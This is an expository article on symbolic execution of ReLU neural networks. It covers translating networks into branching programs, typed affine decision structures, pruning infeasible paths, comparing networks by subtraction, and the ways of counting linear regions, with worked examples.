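# Symbolic execution of neural networks: why simple networks have behaviour that is hard to analyse

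## Neural networks as programs, and what symbolic execution does

Symbolic execution analyses a computer program by running it on symbols instead of numbers. For each route through the code, it works out which inputs follow that route and what formula gives the result. Programmers have used it since the 1970s to find faults and, in favourable cases, to prove that a program has none. Since 2018 researchers have also applied it to neural networks, the trained numerical models behind image recognition and machine translation. Many neural networks have simple code, with no loops and only sums and yes-or-no tests. But the number of routes through the code can double with each test, so full symbolic execution is infeasible for nearly every network in practical use.

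### What a feedforward network is

A feedforward neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the input might be the brightness of 784 pixels and the output ten scores, one per digit; the digit with the highest score is the answer. The input passes once through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, from the input or the previous layer, and computes several weighted sums of them. It then adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function, to each result. The unit that produces one number in a layer's output is called a neuron. The weights and the added constants (the biases) are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs are close to the desired ones on example data, after which they stay fixed.

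*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together map an input x to f(Ax + b). A layer with m inputs and n neurons therefore has nm weights and n biases. The whole network computes the composition of its layers.

The most common activation function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: max(0, x). It passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron whose sum is negative is "off", and otherwise it is "on". All the complexity of such a network comes from this one small function. Without it, two layers in a row would collapse into one, since

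W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A function of that form is affine, and a stack of a hundred affine layers can do no more than a single one. With ReLUs in between, as Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes, a network can approximate any continuous function.

### The text and the function

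Computer scientists distinguish a program's syntax, which is its text, from its semantics, which is the function it computes. The two can differ greatly in size. An "if" adds one line to the text but can double the number of paths through the program.

Two tiny networks in Bollig's lecture notes show how little a network's program text may reveal about what it computes. Both have two inputs, one layer of three ReLU neurons, and one output. In one, the neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. Since max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) = x₂, the output is x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), the larger of the two inputs. The other has the same layout, with weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this one computes, and gives three sample values: 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93).

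At (−1, −2), the same weights give about 1.07, although the maximum is −1. This error is much larger than those samples suggest, and sampling a few more points might or might not have exposed it.

### Running a program on symbols

Testing checks one input at a time, while a formal proof covers all inputs but takes much more work. Symbolic execution began as a middle way between them. King (1975), at IBM, extended a program's ordinary operations to accept symbols and return formulas, and built the idea into a debugging system named EFFIGY. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) gave a fuller account and cited parallel work from 1975 by Lori Clarke, who built a test-data generator, and by Boyer, Elspas and Levitt, who built a debugging system named SELECT.

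A four-line program with two branches is enough to show the method:

```
y = 2*x - 6
if y < 0:  y = 0
if x > 10: y = y - x
return y
```

The variable x receives the symbol a instead of a number. The analysis tracks the next statement to execute, the current value of each variable as a formula in a, and the path condition, which is the set of constraints on a from the branches taken so far. The path condition starts as "true" because there are no constraints yet.

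After line 1, y has the value 2a − 6. Line 2 tests whether 2a − 6 is negative, which is true when a < 3. Some values of a pass this test and some fail it, so the execution forks into two copies. The first copy adds a < 3 to its path condition and sets y to 0, while the second adds a ≥ 3 and leaves y unchanged. At line 3, the first copy does not fork, because a cannot exceed 10 when a < 3, and the program returns 0. The second copy forks again because both outcomes are possible when a ≥ 3.

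| Line 2 | Line 3 | Path condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken | not taken | a < 3 | 0 |
| not taken | not taken | 3 ≤ a ≤ 10 | 2a − 6 |
| not taken | taken | a > 10 | a − 6 |
| taken | taken | a < 3 and a > 10 | none: no input takes this path |

Two branches give four combinations, three of which are feasible, meaning that at least one input follows each. The table describes the program completely and lets us prove claims about infinitely many inputs at once. For instance, the result is never negative, because each of the three formulas is zero or more wherever its path condition holds.

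It is easy to see that no number is both below 3 and above 10, but the same check with hundreds of inputs needs software. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula with arithmetic in it and either returns values that make the formula true or reports that none exist. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes using the solver to establish which paths are feasible and whether any input on a path violates the property of interest. To find out whether the program above can return 21, we give the solver each path condition together with the equation "result = 21". For the path with a > 10, it returns a = 27.

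A linear-programming solver is more limited. It takes a list of linear inequalities and finds a point that satisfies all of them, or reports that none exists. It can also find which of the points that satisfy them makes a given weighted sum largest. It cannot express "or", so it cannot represent a choice between branches. But on a single path the branches are already chosen, so if the program's arithmetic is linear, a linear-programming solver is enough for that path.

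King presented the method as an ideal and described where real programs depart from it. A loop whose length depends on the input forks on every pass, so most programs have an infinite tree of paths, as does King's example procedure for raising X to the power Y. An array reference such as A(I) is ambiguous when I is a symbol. Even for modest programming languages, no theorem prover can settle every branch condition. Finite trees are much easier to handle. A binary search through five array elements, for example, produced only eleven finished paths. If the tree is finite and the programmer has stated what counts as a correct output, then exploring every path and proving the program correct are, in King's phrase, "exactly the same process".

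Practical tools arrived much later; lecture slides from the University of Washington date them from 2005, with the use of SMT solvers. Most of these tools don't try to explore every path. A popular approach is concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"), which runs the program on an actual input, records the path condition, then negates one of its constraints and has a solver find an input that takes the other branch. Even a partial search can be useful. Baldoni and colleagues report that symbolic tools at Microsoft found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered files, turned up during the development of Windows 7. They consider exhaustive search unlikely to scale beyond small applications, since the number of paths may grow exponentially, a problem known as path explosion. The computation needed for each path also matters, and *Symbolic Execution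 in Practice* (2025), a survey of uses in computer security, still names constraint solving as the main bottleneck.

### From network to code

Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, give rules that turn a trained network into an ordinary program:

- Write the layers one below another, in order, so that each works on the values the previous one left behind.
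- For the weighted sums of a layer, write a single assignment, x ← Wx + b.
- For each ReLU neuron, write one "if" that sets the neuron's value to zero when its sum is negative.

Applied to Bollig's network for the maximum, the rules produce this:

```
(h1, h2, h3) = (x1 - x2, x2, -x2)
if h1 < 0: h1 = 0
if h2 < 0: h2 = 0
if h3 < 0: h3 = 0
return h1 + h2 - h3
```

The program for Bollig's other network has the same five lines with different constants, and the code shows why the sample values were misleading. All three neurons are on at (3, 2), and only h3 is off at (4, 9) and (4, 93), so the three tests covered two paths. The input (−1, −2) follows a third path, on which only h3 is on and the result is roughly x₁ − x₂ + 0.07, which does not resemble a maximum.

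Using one "if" per neuron makes the program text exponentially shorter but leaves the number of paths through it unchanged. Schlüter and Nolte point out that the ReLU step of a layer with n neurons, written as a single function, needs 2ⁿ separate cases, one for each combination of on and off neurons. Written neuron by neuron, it needs n statements with two cases each.

These programs lack nearly everything that makes ordinary code hard to analyse. They have no side effects, since they read only their input and change only their own variables. They also need no loops. An implementation may use one to add up a neuron's weighted inputs, but the number of passes equals the size of the previous layer, so a programmer could write out the sum instead. Recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences, appear to contain a loop, but Albarghouthi similarly points out that the length of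 the input fixes the number of passes, so one can unroll the loop before running the network.

Written out in full, the program has one multiplication per weight and one addition per bias, so its length is proportional to the number of parameters. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons, the last of which gives the scores, has 8,180 parameters. The three layers before the last, called hidden layers, contain thirty neurons. Each of these adds one "if" statement, so there are a little over a billion combinations of outcomes, though some may be infeasible.

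The translation removes three of the obstacles that King listed: the infinite tree, the ambiguous array references and the undecidable conditions. The conditions become decidable because affine functions remain affine under composition. Whenever an execution reaches an "if", the value under test is an affine function of the original inputs, so the test adds one linear inequality to the path condition. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) prove that every path condition therefore describes a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The polyhedra cover the whole input space without overlapping, and the network computes one affine function on each of them. The Dortmund group represents the result as a typed affine decision structure (TADS), a decision tree with linear inequalities at its branching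 points and affine functions at its leaves. The TADS is equivalent to the original network on every input.

Two groups applied symbolic execution to neural networks in 2018. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Sun and colleagues, appeared in May. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the method states in a logic of linear arithmetic which parts of the network's behaviour the tests should reach, runs the network on actual inputs, and then searches for new inputs to meet the remaining goals. In July, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues published *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which translated a ReLU network into imperative code so that a path through the network became a path through a program. Their tool, DeepCheck, followed only the paths of chosen images. They warned that the plain translation produces programs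 that are very complex to analyse, and that even a path condition with one symbolic variable can be hard for an SMT solver to handle, because the constraints are conceptually simple but very long.

The Dortmund researchers Schlüter and Nolte argue that, in general, a network's simple syntax stands "in hard conflict" with its complex semantics. They think this gap partly explains the success of deep learning. Training at scale needs programs that run fast and are easy to adjust, and difficult tasks need functions that can behave in many different ways. A network provides both, but at the expense of being easy to understand.

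### The argument

Put as an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The program is simple. It has no loops, no memory to track and one kind of branch, and its length is proportional to the number of parameters.
2. Its distinct behaviours can grow exponentially. With n ReLU neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and each feasible one has its own affine formula.
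3. The work of analysis grows with the number of behaviours.

Hence trained networks are hard to analyse.

It seems safe to call a ReLU network's program simple if "simple" refers to the kinds of statement it contains. The program for a network with a billion parameters still has a billion constants.

*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) states in one place that the complexity of a network grows exponentially with its size, and in another that the complexity of the functions a network can represent grows exponentially. Only the second claim is about what is possible, and it allows for large networks with few behaviours. In the extreme case, a network whose weights are all zero computes a constant, however many neurons it has. How complex networks are after training is an empirical question. Schlüter and Nolte say that most networks stay below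 the bound of 2ⁿ, but that the growth is still exponential.

Having more distinct behaviours means more work for any method that visits every path, but a proof may not need to visit them all. For example, in the network that computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + … + max(0, xₙ), each choice of signs for the inputs gives a different affine formula. All 2ⁿ paths are therefore feasible and distinct, and no computer could list them when n = 300. But we can prove in one line that the output is never negative, because every term in the sum is zero or more.

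## A seven-neuron network executed in full

In most networks, unlike in that sum of ReLUs, some paths are infeasible, because the outcome of one test often settles another. Schlüter and Nolte illustrate this with a network small enough to execute completely by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, a first layer of four ReLU neurons, a second layer of three, and one output. Their translation rules turn it into a ten-line program:

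```
(h1, h2, h3, h4) = (a + 2b, a - 2b, -a - 2b, -a + 2b)
if h1 < 0: h1 = 0
if h2 < 0: h2 = 0
if h3 < 0: h3 = 0
if h4 < 0: h4 = 0
(k1, k2, k3) = (h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 - 2, h1 - 6, h4 - 6)
if k1 < 0: k1 = 0
if k2 < 0: k2 = 0
if k3 < 0: k3 = 0
return -k1 + 3*k2 + 3*k3
```

Seven "if" statements allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of outcomes, but only 13 of them matter. The first layer eliminates most of the other 115.

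### Four patterns out of sixteen

The four sums in the first line form two pairs, since −a − 2b is the negative of a + 2b, and −a + 2b is the negative of a − 2b. When a + 2b is positive, h1 is on and h3 is off, and when it is negative, the reverse is true. The same holds for h2 and h4. Each pair therefore has two possible outcomes instead of four, so the layer has 2 × 2 = 4 activation patterns instead of 16.

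With a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, the lines a + 2b = 0 and a − 2b = 0 cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges. Each wedge has one pattern of on and off neurons. On each line, both sums of a pair are zero, so both neurons count as on, but their output would be zero even if they counted as off.

### One matrix and one vector per path

Take the right-hand wedge, where h1 and h2 are on. The first line of the program multiplies the input by a matrix with four rows, one per neuron. Switching off h3 and h4 replaces their rows with zeros:

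```
[  1   2 ]         [ 1   2 ]
[  1  -2 ]   -->   [ 1  -2 ]
[ -1  -2 ]         [ 0   0 ]
[ -1   2 ]         [ 0   0 ]
```

The second layer's matrix has rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and its constants are −2, −6 and −6. Multiplying this matrix by the one on the right above gives the rows (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 0). So in this wedge the second layer's three sums are 2a − 2, a + 2b − 6 and −6. These formulas are in terms of a and b, so we no longer need the values of h1 to h4.

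Schlüter and colleagues write the general procedure as rules that act on the part of the network still to run, the affine function computed so far, and the path condition. The rule for a weighted sum composes its affine function with the stored one, which takes one matrix multiplication and one addition. At a ReLU, the execution forks as usual, and the "off" copy also sets one row of the matrix and the matching constant to zero.

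Each path therefore needs only one matrix and one vector, besides its condition. For a layer of r neurons in a network with n inputs, these contain r × n weights and r constants, however many layers came before. In an ordinary program, the formula for a variable may grow with every statement.

The same substitution in the other three wedges gives every test of the second layer as a linear inequality on the inputs:

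| Wedge | On in the first layer | Sum for k1 | Sum for k2 | Sum for k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | h1, h2 | 2a − 2 | a + 2b − 6 | −6 |
| top | h1, h4 | 4b − 2 | a + 2b − 6 | −a + 2b − 6 |
| bottom | h2, h3 | −4b − 2 | −6 | −6 |
| left | h3, h4 | −2a − 2 | −6 | −a + 2b − 6 |

One line of code, "if k1 < 0", thus stands for four different tests, depending on what happened in the layer before.

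### Thirteen paths and ten formulas

The four wedges with eight outcomes each would leave 32 paths. Two facts reduce the number further. Where the table has −6, the neuron is off and the test has one outcome. And k1 must be on whenever k2 or k3 is: if h1 or h4 is at least 6, the sum of all four is at least 6 too, which is well above the 2 that k1 needs. What remains is this:

| Wedge | On in the second layer | Further condition | Output |
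|---|---|---|---|
| right | none | a < 1 | 0 |
| right | k1 | a ≥ 1 and a + 2b < 6 | −2a + 2 |
| right | k1, k2 | a + 2b ≥ 6 | a + 6b − 16 |
| top | none | b < 1/2 | 0 |
| top | k1 | b ≥ 1/2, a + 2b < 6 and −a + 2b < 6 | −4b + 2 |
| top | k1, k2 | a + 2b ≥ 6 and −a + 2b < 6 | 3a + 2b − 16 |
| top | k1, k3 | a + 2b < 6 and −a + 2b ≥ 6 | −3a + 2b − 16 |
| top | k1, k2, k3 | a + 2b ≥ 6 and −a + 2b ≥ 6 | 8b − 34 |
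| bottom | none | b > −1/2 | 0 |
| bottom | k1 | b ≤ −1/2 | 4b + 2 |
| left | none | a > −1 | 0 |
| left | k1 | a ≤ −1 and −a + 2b < 6 | 2a + 2 |
| left | k1, k3 | −a + 2b ≥ 6 | −a + 6b − 16 |

We can check a row by running the network on a specific input. At (10, 2) the first layer gives 14, 6, 0 and 0. The second gives k1 = 20 − 2 = 18, k2 = 14 − 6 = 8 and k3 = 0, so the output is −18 + 24 = 6. The point lies in the right-hand wedge with a + 2b = 14, so the third row applies, and it also gives 10 + 12 − 16 = 6.

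Each of the thirteen regions has positive area in the plane. Eleven more paths are feasible, but only for inputs exactly on one of the two lines between the wedges. These paths add no new behaviour, since the formulas on either side of a line give the same output on that line.

Four of the thirteen activation patterns output 0, so the network has thirteen linear pieces if we count patterns and ten if we count distinct affine functions, both far below 128. The four zero regions form one rectangle, with a between −1 and 1 and b between −1/2 and 1/2, which the two lines cut into triangles. It is a rectangle because h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 equals |a + 2b| + |a − 2b|, which is the larger of 2|a| and 4|b|, and k1 stays off while this sum is below 2.

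### The tree

Schlüter and Nolte arrange the thirteen paths as a decision tree. The root tests a + 2b ≥ 0, both branches then test a − 2b ≥ 0, and the second layer's tests follow. The tree has 12 tests and 13 leaves; without pruning, it would have 127 tests and 128 leaves. Evaluating the network on an input takes three to five yes-or-no tests, followed by one weighted sum.

This tree, whose tests are linear inequalities and whose leaves are affine functions, is the network's typed affine decision structure (TADS). "Typed" means that all the tests and leaves take the same number of inputs and all the leaves return the same number of outputs. The example has two inputs and one output. A TADS is called a "structure" rather than a tree because two branches may later share a node.

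Schlüter and colleagues prove that a TADS gives the same output as its network on every input by comparing the ordinary and symbolic executions step by step. Before the first statement, the stored function returns the input unchanged and the path condition is "true", so the two executions agree. Each rule preserves this agreement. If the stored function, applied to the original input, gives the network's current values before a weighted sum or ReLU, it also does so afterwards. At every test, the input satisfies exactly one of the two conditions, so it reaches exactly one leaf, whose formula gives the network's output.

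### Removing paths that no input takes

In the example we could see which patterns were impossible. For larger networks, a linear-programming solver has to find them, and checking each pattern takes time polynomial in the length of its path condition. Schlüter's dissertation *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025), which renames these trees AffTrees, describes how to check a whole tree without solving more linear programs than necessary.

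Checking paths from the root downwards saves work, because if no input satisfies the first few conditions on a path, no input satisfies a longer list that starts with them, and the whole subtree below can be skipped. The solver's answers can also be reused. When the solver finds a path feasible, it returns a point that satisfies the path condition. That point must fall on one side of the next test, so that side is feasible and only the other side needs the solver. For example, the point (10, 2) satisfies both a + 2b ≥ 0 and a − 2b ≥ 0, so the branch where both hold is feasible. For a tree with n leaves, this reuse cuts the number of linear programs from about 2n to n.

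Thin paths, such as the eleven in the example, need a slightly different test. A linear-programming solver uses "at least" and "at most" constraints, so it reports a point on the line a + 2b = 0 as a valid solution. Schlüter also gives a linear program that finds the largest ball inside a region. If the ball's radius is zero, the region is flat, and we can drop it because its neighbours already give the right output there.

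To see how much pruning helps, Schlüter built the trees of 3,000 trained networks with two to four layers of 5 to 20 neurons. The training data came from six datasets with 4 to 30 input features. Every architecture had infeasible paths, and the share of infeasible branches rose with depth. In these networks, the first hidden layer had infeasible paths only if it had more neurons than the network had inputs, as in the example, which has four neurons and two inputs. A narrow layer also limited what later layers could do, since they receive only its output.

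Early pruning has a large effect because pruning a node removes every path below it. In a tree of depth 30, pruning one infeasible node at depth 10 avoids a subtree with about a million leaves. But the experiment covers only small networks, and pruning cannot remove a path that some input takes.

### Merging equal parts, and why no standard form exists

The four leaves with output 0 can be merged into one without changing the function, so ten leaves remain, one per formula. More generally, Schlüter and colleagues prove that if two nodes of a TADS compute the same function, one can redirect every branch that leads to the first node to the second and delete what is no longer reachable, provided that this creates no loop.

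Such merging works extremely well for circuits of true-or-false signals. A binary decision diagram tests the input bits in a fixed order, and merging all its equal parts gives the only reduced diagram for that function and order. Two circuits are therefore equivalent exactly when their reduced diagrams, with inputs tested in the same order, are identical.

Schlüter and colleagues give two reasons not to expect a smallest standard form for neural networks. Unlike bits, linear inequalities are not independent. For example, a + 2b ≥ 6 already implies a ≥ 1 in the right-hand wedge. Such dependencies make some paths infeasible, which rules out a smallest standard form.

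The other reason is that a fixed order of tests needs a fixed list of tests, and a network has none, because the inequality tested at a neuron depends on which earlier neurons are on. Neuron k1 alone contributes four inequalities. In a trained network, two inequalities are practically never the same, so the size of a tree that tested all of them in one order would typically be doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

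The group can guarantee only that its reductions end in a structure that no further reduction of the same kind can shrink. Another structure for the same function may be smaller. The way a network is written also affects the structure's size. Schlüter compares max(ReLU(x), ReLU(y)) with ReLU(max(x, y)), which are equal for all x and y. Executing the first expression gives eight paths, five of them feasible, while executing the second gives four. Some image-recognition networks apply a maximum and a ReLU in succession, so applying the maximum first saves work without changing the output.

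Equal subtrees are also rare in practice. The leaves hold affine functions with real-number coefficients, and in a trained network two of these functions are very unlikely to match. Matches are more likely in classifiers, whose leaves each hold one of a few class labels. Suppose we use the example network to answer "yes" when its output is positive and "no" otherwise. In the bottom wedge the output is either 0 or 4b + 2, and the latter applies only where b ≤ −1/2, so the output is never positive. Both leaves become "no", so the test between them can be removed and the wedge becomes one leaf. In Schlüter's preliminary trials, merges of this kind seldom reached above the last few levels. Still, most of a binary tree's nodes are near the bottom, and the check takes little compute.

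### Leaving paths unexplored

Symbolic execution can stop early when the full tree is too large. Schlüter and Nolte define a partial TADS as one whose leaves may hold the values of a hidden layer instead of the final output. Each leaf also stores the number of the next program statement to execute. All leaves use the same program, so one copy is enough. To extend a path, one looks up the next statement and applies the matching rule.

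Their illustration uses the same seven-neuron network. For inputs with a + 2b ≥ 0, execution stops after the first "if", and the leaf holds the four values a + 2b, a − 2b, −a − 2b and −a + 2b. For inputs with both a + 2b < 0 and a − 2b < 0, it stops after the second "if", and the leaf holds 0, 0, −a − 2b and −a + 2b. The remaining inputs go through the third "if". Every input still reaches a leaf with correct values, but the rest of the network has yet to run.

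A partial tree saves time and memory but is incomplete, so a property that holds at every finished leaf may still fail at an unfinished one. It is useful for following only the paths that matter for a given question.

Restricting the inputs is another way to get a smaller tree. Nolte and colleagues call this precondition projection. It puts tests for the chosen region in front of the tree, leaves the function undefined outside that region, and prunes paths that have become infeasible. If we let a range from 9 to 11 and b from 1 to 3, then a − 2b is at least 3 and a + 2b at least 11, so pruning removes twelve of the thirteen leaves. The remaining leaf is a + 6b − 16, so the output lies between −1 and 13 throughout the region. The analysis is complete for this region but doesn't cover inputs outside it. Even with such restrictions, Nolte and colleagues concede that TADS do not yet scale as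 efficiently as the leading verification tools.

### Subtracting one network from another

We can check whether two networks compute the same function by subtracting one tree from the other. Comparing the trees node by node doesn't work because they have no standard form. To subtract, we attach a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first. An input that follows a path through the combined tree satisfies one path condition from each original tree, and the leaf at the end of the path holds the difference of the two affine functions. After we remove the infeasible paths, the two networks agree everywhere exactly when every remaining leaf is the zero function.

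As an example, suppose someone simplifies the seven-neuron network by deleting k3, so that the output is −k1 + 3k2. Symbolic execution of the smaller network gives ten leaves. Subtracting its tree from the original gives 13 × 10 = 130 combinations, of which 13 are feasible. Ten of these have difference 0. In the other three, where k3 used to be on, the differences are

(−3a + 2b − 16) − (−4b + 2) = −3a + 6b − 18

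(8b − 34) − (3a + 2b − 16) = −3a + 6b − 18

(−a + 6b − 16) − (2a + 2) = −3a + 6b − 18.

So deleting k3 has no effect where −a + 2b is below 6, and elsewhere it lowers the output by 3(−a + 2b − 6). The subtraction gives every input on which the networks differ, with the size and sign of the difference, whereas testing might have given only one such input.

Two trained networks will hardly ever be exactly equal, so a more useful question is whether they ever differ by more than some tolerance ε. Schlüter and colleagues answer it with the same operations. If t₁ and t₂ are the two trees, they compute

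ReLU(t₁ − t₂ − ε) + ReLU(t₂ − t₁ − ε),

which is zero wherever the networks are within ε of each other and positive elsewhere.

They tried this on two small networks trained with different settings on a continuous version of "exclusive or". The target output was 0 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of a square and 1 at the other two. The tree for the difference was only about twice as large as the original trees, although it could have grown to the product of their sizes. With a tolerance of 0.3, eight regions of disagreement remained, all near the middle of the square, far from the corners that fixed the training target. When the outputs were turned into classes with a threshold of 0.5, the networks agreed in the middle and disagreed along the borders between the classes, where a small difference in output can change the class.

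Schlüter applied subtraction to a larger network, with four hidden layers of ten neurons each, that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. He compared two versions of the network, one with the person's sex set to male and the other with it set to female. Each nonzero leaf of the difference describes a group of people for whom changing only the recorded sex changes the prediction. Forty ReLUs give up to 2⁴⁰ paths, about a trillion. After pruning, the "male" tree had 81,803 nodes and the "female" tree had 10,789. Their difference had 808,713 nodes, out of a possible 882 million or so.

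These figures cover only inputs whose numerical features are each within one standard deviation of their average, so part of the reduction is due to this restriction and not to pruning. The network had forty neurons, and the analysis ran on a machine with 256 processor cores and two terabytes of memory.

Schlüter and colleagues prove that comparing two TADS has quadratic complexity in their number of regions. This is modest for small trees, but a tree may be exponentially larger than its network, and both trees must be built before the comparison can start.

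## How many linear pieces a network can have

A tree's size relative to its network depends on how many of the network's paths are feasible. The seven-neuron network has 13 feasible paths, 24 if thin ones are included, or 10 if paths with the same formula count as one. Researchers face the same choice when they count the pieces of larger networks. Different groups have used different definitions, so a count means little unless its definition is given.

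### Six ways to count

An activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. All inputs with the same pattern form an activation region, so each feasible path has exactly one activation region. If gᵢ is the affine function of the input that neuron i tests under that pattern, the region is the set

{x : gᵢ(x) > 0 for every neuron that is on, and gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every neuron that is off}.

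"Linear region" is a looser term for a part of the input space on which the network computes one affine function. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, collected six definitions from the literature, no two of them equivalent. Their example has inputs x and y and two layers of three ReLU neurons:

```
(h1, h2, h3) = ReLU(x, y, -y)
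(k1, k2, k3) = ReLU(-h1 + h2 - h3, h2, h3)
return k1 - k2 + k3
```

This network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Of its 64 combinations of on and off, seven are feasible:

| Inputs | Neurons on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | h2, k1, k2 | 0 |
| x > 0, y > x | h1, h2, k1, k2 | −x |
| x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | h1, h2, k2 | −y |
| x ≤ 0, y < 0 | h3, k3 | −y |
| x > 0, y < 0 | h1, h3, k3 | −y |
| x ≤ 0, y = 0 | none | 0 |
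| x > 0, y = 0 | h1 | 0 |

Each region with y = 0 is half of a line, so it has no area. The network has seven, five, four or three regions, depending on the definition of a region.

| Name | What counts as one region | max(−y, min(0, −x)) | Seven-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with one activation pattern | 7 | 24 |
| Proper activation region | an activation region that is not flat | 5 | 13 |
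| Convex region | one convex piece, when as few as possible fill the space | 4 | 10 |
| Open connected region | a largest open, connected set on which the function is affine | 3 | 10 |
| Closed connected region | a largest closed, connected set, not flat, on which the function is affine | 3 | 10 |
| Affine region | a largest set, not flat, on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 | 10 |

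The count is four because the three areas with output −y join into one area with an inward corner at the origin. That area is not convex, so filling it takes two convex pieces.

The open and closed versions can give different counts. The output is also 0 on the half-line y = 0, x > 0, so the closed region for the formula 0 includes this half-line, which runs through the middle of the area with output −y. In a function that Zanotti constructed, a thin strip of this kind connects two areas that otherwise don't touch, so they count as one closed region but two open ones. Stargalla and colleagues show that the counts never rise from the top of the list to the bottom, and that the count can strictly fall at each step. They also trace several published errors to mixing definitions. For example, an algorithm by Wang meant for closed connected regions merges activation regions, but a closed connected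 region need not be a union of activation regions.

For symbolic execution, it matters whether we count activation patterns or pieces of the function the network computes. If we set all the output weights of a network to zero, its activation regions stay the same, but the function becomes constant and has one region by each of the other four definitions. Activation regions therefore measure how many paths an analysis may have to follow, while the other counts measure how many pieces the function has. The upper bounds below hold for proper activation regions, and so for every count beneath them in the list. The lower bounds hold for connected regions, so they apply to the function as well as the program.

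### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between on and off where its weighted sum is zero. These points form a straight line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. The number of regions is the number of parts the hyperplanes cut the input space into.

For lines in a plane, we can count the parts by drawing one line at a time. The k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most k segments. Each segment cuts one existing part in two, so the k-th line adds at most k parts. Starting from one part, n lines give at most

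1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2.

The same argument works with d inputs. Let r(n, d) be the largest number of parts for n hyperplanes. The last hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the other n − 1 cut into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing part. Hence r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1). Binomial coefficients obey the same rule, and the solution is

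r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n. Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that n hyperplanes reach this number exactly when they are in general position, which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three meet in a point. The first layer of the seven-neuron network could have had 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions, but its four lines coincide in pairs, which leaves four.

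A layer of 40 neurons has at most 41 regions with one input, 821 with two, 10,701 with three and about 1.2 billion with ten. With 40 or more inputs, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, so every combination of on and off neurons can occur. This agrees with Schlüter's finding that only first layers with more neurons than inputs had infeasible paths.

For a fixed number of inputs d, the maximum grows only as a power of the width n, roughly as nᵈ. With two inputs, doubling the layer from 40 to 80 neurons raises the maximum about fourfold, from 821 to 3,241. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same few weights at every position in an image, usually have hyperplanes that are not in general position. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the exact maximum for one such layer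 and found it much smaller than the sum of binomials.

### A sawtooth from forty neurons

Forty neurons can produce far more than 41 pieces from a single input if we stack them. The construction uses many copies of one small function,

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

For x between 0 and 1/2, only ReLU(x) is on, and T(x) = 2x rises from 0 to 1. For x between 1/2 and 1, both ReLUs are on, and T(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x falls back to 0. So T has two linear pieces on the unit interval. Its values also stay between 0 and 1, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as the reason one copy's output can serve as the next copy's input.

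A second copy takes T(x) as its input. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output rises and falls once. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and the output rises and falls again. T(T(x)) therefore has four pieces, with slopes 4, −4, 4 and −4. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces and their steepness. With 20 copies, the function has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces on the unit interval.

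Each layer can absorb the previous copy's weighted sum into its own weights, so this is a network of 20 layers with two neurons each. It has 40 ReLUs and 121 parameters. A single layer of 40 ReLUs with one input and one output also has 121 parameters, but at most 41 linear pieces.

Each piece is also a separate path. Inside the unit interval, the ReLU(x) neurons are all on except at isolated points, while the ReLU(x − 1/2) neurons take all 2²⁰ on/off combinations. A program with 40 "if" statements and a single input variable can therefore have over a million feasible paths, each with a different formula.

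The construction comes from Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), which puts one more ReLU around each copy. Telgarsky explains the gap with a rule about functions of one variable. If f has k pieces and g has l, their sum has at most k + l pieces, but f applied to g can have k × l. Widening a layer adds terms to a sum, whereas adding a layer applies one function to the result of another.

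Telgarsky shows that a shallow network with fewer pieces cannot come close to the sawtooth either. He takes 2ᵏ evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1, and considers how many of them a network can label correctly. For k = 43, a network with 86 layers and at most two neurons per layer labels every point correctly, but any two-layer network with up to 2¹⁹ = 524,288 neurons per layer gets at least a sixth of them wrong.

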